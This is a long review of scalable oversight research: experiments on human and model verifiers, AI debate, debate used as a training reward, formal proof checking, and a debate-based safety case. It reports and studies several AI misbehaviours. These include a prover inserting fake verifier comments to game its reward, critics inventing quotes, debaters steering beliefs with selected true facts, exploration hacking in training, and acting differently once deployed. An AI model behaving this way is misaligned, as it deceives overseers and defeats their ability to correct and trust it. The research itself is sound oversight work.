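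Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a defect in the code, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A protocol that requires a second opinion only when the verifier feels unsure would miss most of these cases.

### Seeing the model's verdict first

These studies differ in so many ways that comparing their results can't show which difference mattered:

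| Study | People | What they saw from the model | Evidence they received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought | Paid or volunteer participants without the full review | Nothing | Short quotes for and against |
| Shi and colleagues | Online workers | Suggested answers to subtasks | Context that the model selected |
| Worledge and colleagues | Law students | A verdict and explanation | Exact quotes, highlighted on the page |
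| Dong and colleagues | People with teaching experience | A score and reasons, after their own rating | The whole video |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Programmers | Finished code | Basic tests, which passed |

The best test of anchoring kept the task the same and varied the help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had people check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotes, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The study compared ten forms of help, each given to a different group, and concentrated on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker judged 60.5% of these correctly, while people without help judged 71.3% correctly.

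People relied on the fact-checker too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. When they saw only its search results and quotes, they did better on sentences it had judged correctly and no worse on the others. The researchers combined these people's verdicts on the 280 sentences with the fact-checker's verdicts on the other 1,638. Overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people judged the 280 sentences without help. Only the verdicts on those 280 could differ, so people must have gotten about 38 more of them right with the search results and quotes.

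As people gained practice, the quotes stopped helping, and the forms of help that suggested a verdict began to lower accuracy. So a test with newcomers may not predict how well a verifier will do after months of the same work.

The law students also saw a verdict first, and it did them little harm, probably because their assistant was right about 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. Following it blindly would have caused few errors. Gemini was wrong about more than a third of the items in Shi and colleagues' study, so following it blindly would have caused many more. This explanation fits the results, but nobody tested it by varying the assistant's accuracy. Worledge and colleagues also had no group that saw the quotes without the verdict, so the students might have done even better without it.

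Hiding the model's ranking of its answers isn't enough to prevent the problem. Shi and colleagues showed people the possible answers in random order and without Sonnet's confidence. On one test of deception, when Sonnet's favorite answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than chance. Sonnet's reasons may have persuaded them, or people and models may find the same questions misleading.

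This is a difficulty for any protocol with a critic, because an objection suggests a verdict. If a critic says that the total on page 212 is wrong, the treasurer has an answer in mind before she adds up the figures. This hardly matters for a sum, but it could matter a great deal for a claim such as "the supplier's prices were reasonable". She could look at the prices first, give her own opinion, and then read the objection. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for a person's judgment before showing the model's advice, but they haven't tested it. Dong and colleagues used this order with everybody, so their results can't show whether it helped.

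### Evidence and outside knowledge

Jain and colleagues tested the value of evidence directly. Worledge and colleagues tested quotes only together with a verdict, but their results suggest how the quotes may have helped. The assistant cut the time by 30% to 34% on the four requirements that meant searching many pages for particular facts. The check on whether the amount requested matched the complaint was an exception to this pattern, with a saving of 24%.

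When students already knew which page to look at, the saving was only 7%, which couldn't be distinguished from zero. The researchers conclude that such assistants may help most when checking an answer is faster than finding one. This is a reasonable reading, but they didn't vary how much searching a requirement needed.

None of these studies varied whether a claim needed outside knowledge. Dong and colleagues removed planted errors that an expert could not have recognized from the video alone, so their 44% applies only to errors that were visible in the video. An unplanted error in one video suggests that experts can miss mistakes that take outside knowledge to recognize. The narrator placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, a type of cell division, although it happens before meiosis begins. The AI system noticed the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as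 essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it.

In the coding study, participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and people who know more Python may differ in other ways. Still, both results suggest that a verifier can struggle with even a short claim if she lacks the knowledge to interpret it. A protocol would then have to supply that background along with the excerpt, and somebody would have to check that the background is correct.

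### Fatigue, attention and pay

Fatigue is a plausible cause of mistakes, but none of these experiments isolated its effect. Zhang and colleagues represent it in their model of checking as an assumed limit on the number of rounds. In the coding study, people fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second. But they saw the results of their first three tasks between rounds, so feedback and practice could have outweighed any fatigue.

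Shi and colleagues also paid less per hour. Their participants got $15 for a session expected to last an hour, while the law students received a $100 gift card and dinner for four hours. Somebody who gets a fixed fee for an online session can earn more per hour by accepting every suggestion quickly. This might explain part of the difference between the two studies, but neither varied the pay, so it is conjecture. Shi and colleagues also found that people who spent much longer with the model's help weren't reliably more accurate.

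Weak evidence suggests that attention fades after a run of good results. In the coding study, some defects made the supplied tests fail, which alerted the participant. When the next task contained a hidden defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. If the effect is real, it is a problem for protocols that need many checks. A verifier who has just upheld 50 true claims may be less careful with the next one. Her mistakes would then not be independent, although the calculations for repeated checks assume they are.

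## Whether debate helps a limited verifier in experiments

In a whole debate, the debaters have to find the claim worth checking, and the verifier then has to judge it. Researchers usually report only how many final verdicts are right. That number can rise even if the debate never reaches a claim the verifier can check, for example because one debater mentions a fact the verifier didn't know.

In a 2023 progress update, Anthropic describes debate experiments in which the verifier weighs the entire argument instead of narrowing the dispute to a single point. Anthropic expected this to make debates less brittle, but also to make some questions extremely laborious to resolve and others perhaps impossible.

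### What researchers compare debate with

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the verifier decides whether to believe the model. In many versions, the verifier can ask the model questions. Researchers often assign the model the wrong answer half the time.

Whether the model chooses its answer or is assigned one has a large effect on the result. If a model would choose the right answer to 90% of the questions, a verifier who believes everything it says will be right 90% of the time. If the experimenters instead assign its answers by coin toss, the same verifier will be right only 50% of the time. The same debate results could therefore look much better than one kind of consultancy and worse than the other.

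Assigned consultancy, in which the model argues for an answer it was given, tests what happens when the consultant may be trying to mislead. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chose, which is closer to how people use models now. Neither version is simply the correct one, but debate could do better than assigned consultancy and still might not improve on an ordinary model that explains its answer.

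### Debates about a hidden text

The early trials used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates between people, and neither significantly improved the verifiers' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the text from the verifier and let the debaters, who had read it, reveal excerpts. Verifiers were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the errors in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

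In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Model verifiers were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% when they had neither the text nor a debate. For human verifiers, the figures were 88% and 60%. More persuasive debaters made the verifiers more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

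The finding about consultants had a weakness, because the AI verifier had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, according to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. If the consultant is wrong half the time, such a verifier does no better than a coin toss. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore trained a verifier whose confidence better matched its accuracy. Stronger debaters still led to more accurate verdicts.

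Hidden text is a special case because a quotation is a local claim. If a debater quotes a sentence from the story, software can confirm that the sentence is there, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the debater. The opponent can also quote a passage that the first debater left out, which nobody does in consultancy. The treasurer's 300-page report is similar, since she can look at any page but can't read them all.

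However, people can confirm that a quotation is accurate and still misunderstand it, as Ought found when an accurate quote about "rich kids" misled people about a film. The comparison with an unaided verifier also favors debate, because a verifier who hasn't seen the text will learn a lot from any honest excerpt. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage shrinks when the verifier can read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence rather than judging it better.

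In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added tasks with no hidden text, including mathematics, programming and logic, with mixed results. In one set of tests, debate did slightly better than consultancy, but it improved on the unaided verifier for only one of four models. *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems* largely reproduced these findings. It also found some evidence that models side with debaters similar to themselves, which could distort any trial where a model replaces the human judge.

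### People who already have an opinion

A verifier may start with a firm but false belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Participants talked either with one AI advisor or with two that argued for opposite answers.

Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across claims about COVID-19 and climate. On COVID-19, people judged claims correctly about 70% of the time after a debate. The advantage over consultancy there was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for skeptics, though the skeptics' gain could be due to chance. These two figures average about 10 points, so the 4-point gain presumably comes from the climate claims.

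Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may remove the advantage that skeptics had under consultancy. But their test of whether debate helped one group more than the other gave a p-value of 0.13, meaning that if debate helped both groups equally, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance about 13% of the time.

The debaters' most common tactic was to present conflicting evidence. Two language models detected this tactic in about two-thirds of the debated claims. Conflicting evidence gives a person something specific to compare, but if one debater cites a study in which masks worked and the other cites one in which they didn't, she can't tell which to believe without examining both.

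*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The topics were scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

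Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. These percentages are consistent with the debate group rising from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people, and the consultancy group falling from 41 to 39 among 80.

The debate group improved, but it started below the 50% that guessing would give. A debate that only made people unsure would also have moved them toward 50%. With groups this small, the final 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, or than the 48.8% after consultancy. Accuracy on related questions rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, and Carro and colleagues' own test gave a p-value of 1.0, so this is no evidence for their claim that the benefit carried over to those questions.

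When several people judged the same debate and the researchers combined their answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Model verifiers gave less consistent results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### When a critic helps a weaker model

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined why debate helps only some verifiers. The prover wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and the critic, a copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. The verifier, a weaker model, then decided whether the solution was right. It could see the whole problem and solution, unlike in a hidden-text task.

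The researchers compared debate with open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with grids. Their score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognizing right solutions and for recognizing wrong ones. The last two columns show how often the verifier had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Prover and critic | Verifier | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
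|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided verifier at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the verifier checked what the critic said. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone wasn't enough. The two verifiers that gained nothing checked less when there was a critic, and tended to summarize its statement as if it were testimony.

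*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case where debate worked. The prover had to write a program that builds a tree, a branching diagram, with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The program rejected a request as impossible only if s was less than n. Without the critic, the verifier retraced the supplied examples and accepted the program.

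The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the top one. With three nodes, the subtrees have sizes 3, 1 and 1, for a total of 5. A total of 3 is therefore impossible, but the program's check accepts it. The verifier worked through this example and rejected the program. It only had to check a lower bound and one small counterexample, not solve the original problem.

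In another case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n was 0. The verifier, gpt-oss-20B, included this input in a table of checks, but evaluated the program as if it had a special rule for n = 0 that wasn't in the code. It then rejected the objection with high confidence, even though the debate had reduced the question to the behavior of one program on one input.

In the three pairs where debate helped, the verifiers accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, since 94 to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same when the researchers removed all later replies. This supports a shorter procedure in which a critic comments once and the verifier checks the comment, at least for programming and puzzles.

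This explanation rests on only five pairs. In each pair, the critic was better than the verifier and the verifier checked its claims, or both conditions failed, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The size of the gain also depended on the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, mostly because the verifier did better in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues explain that the original prompt had encouraged skepticism and made the verifier reject many correct solutions.

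The critic was also free to agree with the prover and had no reward for misleading anyone. In the pairs where debate helped, the verifiers scored within 3 points of the critic, so copying the critic's verdict would have worked about as well as judging the debate. A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge?* called the setup a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it wasn't adversarial. The results show that a verifier can benefit from a helpful critic, but she needs debate most when she can't assume the critic is helpful.

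A less combative format than debate may work better for very weak verifiers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models with different answers work through their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the models, the weakest verifiers did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger tiers of verifiers did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The researchers suggest that weak verifiers find it easier to check a consensus than to choose between sophisticated opposing arguments. However, the format relies on the two models not agreeing on the same mistake.

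### When a few fact-checks make the verdict worse

In an experiment posted online in 2026, a verifier who could check a few facts did worse than one who could check none, though it should have done at least as well. The experiment's author wrote page-length descriptions of three fictional worlds with the help of a model, along with 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the descriptions and debated each question three times, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one.

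The verifier saw only the debate, but could pick statements from it and ask another model whether the description supported them. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as verifier | Llama 3 8B as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Most of the larger verifier's new mistakes came from a fault in the checking model, not in debate. They happened when the checking model judged a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater to be false. For example, the verifier asked whether the text said that somebody had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed", but the checking model replied "no".

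About 80% of the smaller verifier's new errors had a different cause. It checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then concluded that this debater had the better argument. A person could easily make the same mistake. If the treasurer confirms that one payment has a receipt, she may trust everything else the prover says about the payments.

The result probably isn't general. With no checks, the larger verifier was already right 98% of the time, possibly because the wrong answers were unconvincing, so checking could raise its accuracy by only about two percentage points but could lower it by much more. The 20-check test also covered only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the other tests. The experiment does show that it matters who picks the claim to check. In the ledger debate, the rules send the treasurer to an entry that decides the dispute, while these verifiers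 could use their only check on a claim that didn't help settle it.

### Debate as a reward in training

Debate may stop working when models train on the verifier's verdicts, because they can learn what the verifier gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train, as the verifier.

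In the comparison condition, the prover got a reward when the verifier accepted its answer. It learned to insert fake verifier comments, and by 30% of the way into training it did this about 90% of the time. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse.

In the debate condition, the same model also played the critic, which earned more when the verifier rejected the prover's answer. The verifier stayed reliable for much longer than it did without a critic. The prover's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when rewards came from the true answers. Accuracy then stayed high, which matters more than the higher peak because, without the true answers, nobody can tell when to stop training before accuracy falls.

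This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the verifier was biased toward long text. When the researchers weakened the verifier by taking away its private reasoning and restricting it to short replies, the critic invented quotes and falsely accused the prover of misreading the problem, even within the word limit. Letting the prover reply made the weakened verifier's judgments more reliable.

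The game also didn't fully reduce the question to a local claim, because the verifier had to decide whether the prover's final answer was right. An answer can be right even if one step of the reasoning is wrong, so a verifier that confirmed a flaw might still have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

Critics also learned to mislead in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as verifier. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language. When it had two turns, it sometimes called the solution correct in the first and incorrect in the second, when the prover could no longer reply. The verifier rejected more and more correct solutions.

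The prover's answers nevertheless kept improving under debate, and with this verifier they ended up more accurate than under consultancy. A verifier can apparently be wrong about many individual answers and still reward better ones more often. But this result comes from a single training run per protocol, and the researchers admit that they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts.

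### What these trials could miss

The Qwen result shows why the choice of measure matters. Most earlier experiments measured whether the verifier reached the right verdict. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* argues that the important measure for training is whether the prover's answers become more accurate. The treasurer, who needs a verdict on one report, would care more about the verifier's accuracy. A trial that measures only one can't support a claim about the other.

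Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing the models. For each of 28 questions, it had a model write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. It then favored the solutions and critiques that scored best with a weaker verifier. On programming tasks, choosing solutions by the verifier's score alone lowered the accuracy of the chosen solutions, and adding a critic prevented this. Favoring the critiques that were best at defeating a solution brought no clear further gain.

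This result is a problem for the theory, which relies on each debater looking for its best reply. But the questions may just have been too easy or the selection too weak, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. The sampling noise was also large enough to hide a small benefit.

Many trials also guarantee that one debater has the right answer. Elasky and Nakasako tested what happens without this guarantee, using programming tasks where two copies of GPT-5 each proposed a solution. When both solutions were wrong, the verifier was right only 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after consultancy. The verifier seems to have assumed that one of two confident opponents must be right. Experiments that always include a right answer can't reveal this problem, although a real verifier may face it often.

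Irving has said that studies so far have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Such arguments are especially unlikely to appear in short debates. Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of at most 100 words, whereas even the honest physics arguments from 2020 contained dozens of claims.

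## What stays unchecked when every local verdict is right

Suppose the treasurer correctly judges every total, receipt and contract clause that reaches her. She could still sign a report she should have refused. One reason is easiest to see in mathematics, where software can already check every step of an argument.

### Checking what a formal proof proves

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents proved it in Lean, using 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People sometimes commented on priorities, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

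Somebody has to read that line. If it had contained the extra condition that a equals b, the equation would have been 2a<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup>, which has no solution because the nth root of 2 is not a fraction. Lean would have accepted a short, correct proof, but Fermat's theorem would still have lacked a formal proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the team used a program called a comparator to rule out such errors, and that the program confirmed that the goal matched the statement of the theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

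The proof relies on advanced ideas such as modular forms, but a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't have to check how the agents defined them, because the final statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. A bad definition along the way could waste the agents' time, but it couldn't make Lean accept a false final statement.

The agents did check one another's intermediate statements, mainly to avoid wasted work. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma. Before anyone tried to use it, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about.

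Definitions matter more when people care about the intermediate results too. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. They received 60 statements to prove, along with the definitions those statements use. Without fixed definitions, an agent asked to prove that a curve is "modular" could define the word so loosely that every curve qualifies.

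Correct local verdicts also have to fit together. In the August run, the agents' platform checked each theorem separately, assuming the theorems it depended on were true. If theorems A and B relied on each other, both could pass although neither had a proof. When the platform marked Fermat's theorem "proved", one of the agents therefore told the team that the proof still needed an independent recheck. The proof passed this recheck, which meant recompiling everything from source, matching each proof to its statement, and confirming that the chain of theorems had no circular dependencies or extra axioms.

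The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who was leading his own project to formalize the theorem, also compiled the code and ran the comparator. In his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he confirms that the proof checks out. He adds that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new from it about Fermat's theorem, because he was already 99.9% sure the theorem had been proved. He is still writing a document that lets people explore the modern proof, because a correct verdict from Lean doesn't show why the theorem is true.

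The checking software can be wrong too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a bogus proof, short enough to fit in a screenshot, appear as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. It shows why a second checker is useful, but it is not evidence against Anthropic's proof, which also passed two external checkers.

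### When the statement is a long list

For some theorems, even the final statement is hard to read. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof of the theorem that classifies them is about 15,000 pages long. In October, Axiom Math published a 43.1-million-line Lean version, which its agents wrote in 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

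According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. To know what Lean has verified, a reader has to understand the formal definitions of a finite simple group and of all 44 families and exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10<sup>53</sup> elements, so no definition could list them all.

Checking the proof in Lean would catch some mistakes in these definitions. If the entry for the Monster accidentally described some other group, the list would be missing a simple group, so the theorem would be false and Lean would not accept a proof. But if one family's definition were too broad, the theorem would be easier to prove. In the extreme case, an entry that meant "any other finite simple group" would make the theorem trivial. A reader should therefore look hardest for definitions that include too much.

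Complete checking found mistakes that people had missed. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for an important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and prove the theorem another way. In all, Axiom lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, plus many small errors such as missing assumptions.

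Outside mathematics, it is harder to say what an answer is supposed to establish. Suppose the charity's audit counts a payment as proper if it has a genuine invoice and falls within the grant period. The treasurer could correctly find all 1,024 payments proper and still miss that the charity bought pumps from the director's brother at three times the usual price. A critic can object to an ambiguous question, but the audit's question is clear, even though it isn't the one the donors wanted answered.

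### Winning with true statements

Even when the verifier is asked the right question and reaches the correct verdict, a model can influence what else the verifier believes. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true. The debater could point to many kinds of damage but picks those that suggest neglected maintenance. The verifier correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe but also starts to suspect the maintenance crew, even though nobody debated whether the crew was at fault.

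The half-truths in summaries led readers to a wrong conclusion about the claim under review. Here the conclusion about that claim is right, so a test that counts correct verdicts can't detect the problem.

Holland and colleagues give the debater two objectives. The task objective is to win, and the latent objective is some other effect of the debate. The debater considers only strategies that win often enough, and among these it favors the ones that serve the latent objective. To measure one such effect, let Q be a hidden fact, X the question under debate, and V everything the verifier sees. The disclosure is

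I(Q; V | X),

the number of bits that V reveals about Q beyond what X already reveals. It is zero if the debate carries no information about the hidden fact.

A correct answer can reveal something unintentionally. Suppose 40 receipts are missing, 30 from one of the charity's two offices and 10 from the other, and the treasurer asks for one example. If the model picks a missing receipt at random, it comes from the worse office three times out of four. If the two offices were equally likely beforehand to be the worse one, this example gives about 0.19 bits of information about which one it is. A model that chooses deliberately could take every example from one office to get its manager into trouble, and each receipt would really be missing.

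The main theorem concerns the debate protocol for uncertain human judgments. Holland and colleagues consider a prover that shifts every probability it states slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact. If each shift is smaller than 1/(16d), where d is 150K rounded up and K measures how much small errors can add up, the prover wins almost exactly as often as an honest one. But the amount it discloses about the hidden fact grows in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift, until the fact is fully revealed.

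For an ordinary task, this channel can carry very little information. If K is 1, the largest shift the theorem guarantees to be safe for the prover is about 0.04 percentage points. In the review of 5,000 caffeine studies, shifts of that size would reveal less than a tenth of a bit, and revealing much more would take a debate of hundreds of thousands or even millions of steps. The choice of examples is probably a bigger concern in practice, because one well-chosen example can reveal more than thousands of tiny shifts.

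The theorem also measures information rather than deception. The prover in the proof discloses a real fact, which the verifier might even be glad to know. Holland and colleagues mention that a prover could instead aim to push the verifier toward a chosen belief, but they don't analyze that objective, and they report no experiments with people or models. They cite *Lying with Truths* (2026) as evidence that models can manipulate beliefs without making directly false claims.

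### A check for small, steady bias

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent make a second kind of objection, about the prover's average error over many recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel out, but a steady bias does not. If p̂<sub>s</sub> is the prover's probability at step s, and p̂<sub>s</sub><sup>O</sup> is the share of people who actually say yes, the average error over the last N steps is

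D = (1/N) Σ (p̂<sub>s</sub> − p̂<sub>s</sub><sup>O</sup>).

The verifier upholds the objection if D is at least 1/(4d√N) in either direction. A longer window lets the opponent expose smaller biases. With a window of 256 steps, a prover that shifts every probability by 1/(16d) wins at most one debate in 150. An honest prover with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time.

But the verifier now has to find out what people think about every step in the window. If she collected as many answers for each of 256 steps as the original protocol requires for one step, she would need about 5 billion answers in total when K is 1.

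It also works only against a steady shift in one direction. A prover could raise its probabilities at odd-numbered steps and lower them at even-numbered ones, or do the opposite, depending on the hidden fact. The average error would stay near zero, but the pattern would still encode the hidden fact. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied.

The check wouldn't help with the bridge, because a debater that picks one real crack over another hasn't misstated anything. The researchers suggest limiting the length of debates or who can read them, but note that either limit could also affect whether the verdicts are correct. Another option would be to let the opponent or a random draw choose some of the examples, which would make it harder for one side to control the overall impression, although an opponent can have aims of its own.

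### Judgments that no excerpt can settle

These protocols all end with a claim that somebody can judge from a small amount of text, but some judgments can't be reduced to such a claim. A family might find a model's eulogy cold without being able to point to a bad line, because every sentence is accurate and kind. A critic could say that the third paragraph is too formal, but correcting it might not make the eulogy warmer. Marro and colleagues leave subjective evaluations out of their scheme for this reason.

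Contested values raise a different difficulty. Suppose the charity has to choose between building a well and paying two teachers. A debate could establish what each option costs and how many people it would help. People may still disagree about how much clean water matters compared with schooling, and splitting that question into smaller ones won't settle it. The protocol for uncertain judgments could establish that 55% of people prefer the well, but the charity would still have to decide whether a narrow majority is enough and whose opinions should count.

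Other harms show up only across many answers. Suppose a school uses a model to write reference letters, and the model calls 30% of the boys "brilliant" but only 20% of the girls. Each letter may be fair to the student it describes, so a reviewer could approve every letter and never notice the pattern. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large with a standard statistical test, she would need about 300 letters for boys and 300 for girls.

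In this case, the reviewer can remedy the problem by treating the whole collection as the answer. A critic can then make a claim about it, such as "the word 'brilliant' appears in 90 of these 300 letters and 60 of those 300," which the reviewer can check by counting or with a random sample. The check for steady bias in debate works on the same principle, since an error too small to see in one step becomes visible in the average. However, someone has to keep the letters and think of comparing boys with girls. A protocol that reviews one answer at a time and then discards it can't make this comparison.

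### What a safety case needs besides a sound protocol

A company that wants to use debate to train a model it can trust, and then put that model to work, needs more than correct verdicts. In 2025, the alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In this sketch, an AI company uses a model for its own research. One copy of the model answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in a datacenter without outside connections, for example for 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacenter.

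The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. When both sides play that well, the model gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε of cases.
3. The error rate stays below ε after the model goes into use.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The debate theorems mostly support the second claim, and only under certain conditions, such as the stability of arguments. That claim also needs good human input, meaning that people's verdicts, or a model's predictions of them, reward correct answers reliably enough. If the treasurer and everyone else share a false belief about accounting, a perfectly played debate will lead to the answer that fits that belief. UK AISI therefore restricts the model to research questions on which it expects people to be less systematically biased, and excludes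 questions that involve value judgments.

The first claim could fail because of exploration hacking. A model learns from the strategies it tries, so it could avoid learning a strategy by never trying it. Suppose a model can produce a strong counterargument but never uses it in training, to keep people from seeing it. Training then never rewards the argument, and the debate may look like expert play on both sides. The verifier would judge the final claim correctly and have no sign that a better objection existed.

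UK AISI therefore asks for an exploration guarantee, evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze the prover and keep training its opponent. If the prover's rewards then hardly fall, the opponent was probably already using its strong objections. Another is to use a more trusted model's attempts to estimate how much a model should be able to discover. The team writes that nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and it expects the solution to require looking inside the model. Training could also get stuck for ordinary reasons, for example because a model can't turn something it learned from patterns into an argument people can follow.

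The third claim needs training to continue, because a model could behave well during training and differently in real use. In the sketch, the model's answers and actions keep going through debate after deployment, and the company regularly retrains the model on the results. As a further check on the research papers, a version of the model trained for this purpose debates each paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if every debate supports it.

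### Why a low error rate may not be enough

Continued training corrects errors only after they happen, so the fourth claim requires a setting where a few errors do little damage. If ε is 1% and the model takes 10,000 actions before the next round of training, it may take up to 100 bad ones. The company would lose only some time if each one ruined an experiment, but an ε of 1% is far too high if a single bad action could send the model's code to an outsider.

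Even with a limit on the number of errors, a model that wanted to cause harm could put all 100 in one project, whereas accidental errors would be scattered. The safety case therefore has to estimate the smallest number of bad actions that could together cause an unacceptable outcome. Resetting the datacenter helps because it limits how many actions one copy can coordinate. The company would also have to show that the two copies can't secretly work together.

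UK AISI defines honesty as giving correct answers, so the debater in the bridge example counts as honest even though it turned the verifier against the maintenance crew. This matters most for the copy that answers questions, because persuasion is its only way to affect the world. The sketch requires a separate argument about that copy, covering threats such as persuasion and misleading advice. Holland and colleagues' result suggests that a low error rate wouldn't be enough to make that argument.

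The team doesn't think its sketch can yet support a strong safety argument. It hopes that better techniques will change this, and that companies will combine the argument with others, such as ones based on the model's internal workings. That assessment seems right. The exploration guarantee is missing, and because the claims depend on one another, better debate protocols can't make up for a setting where one error is a disaster.

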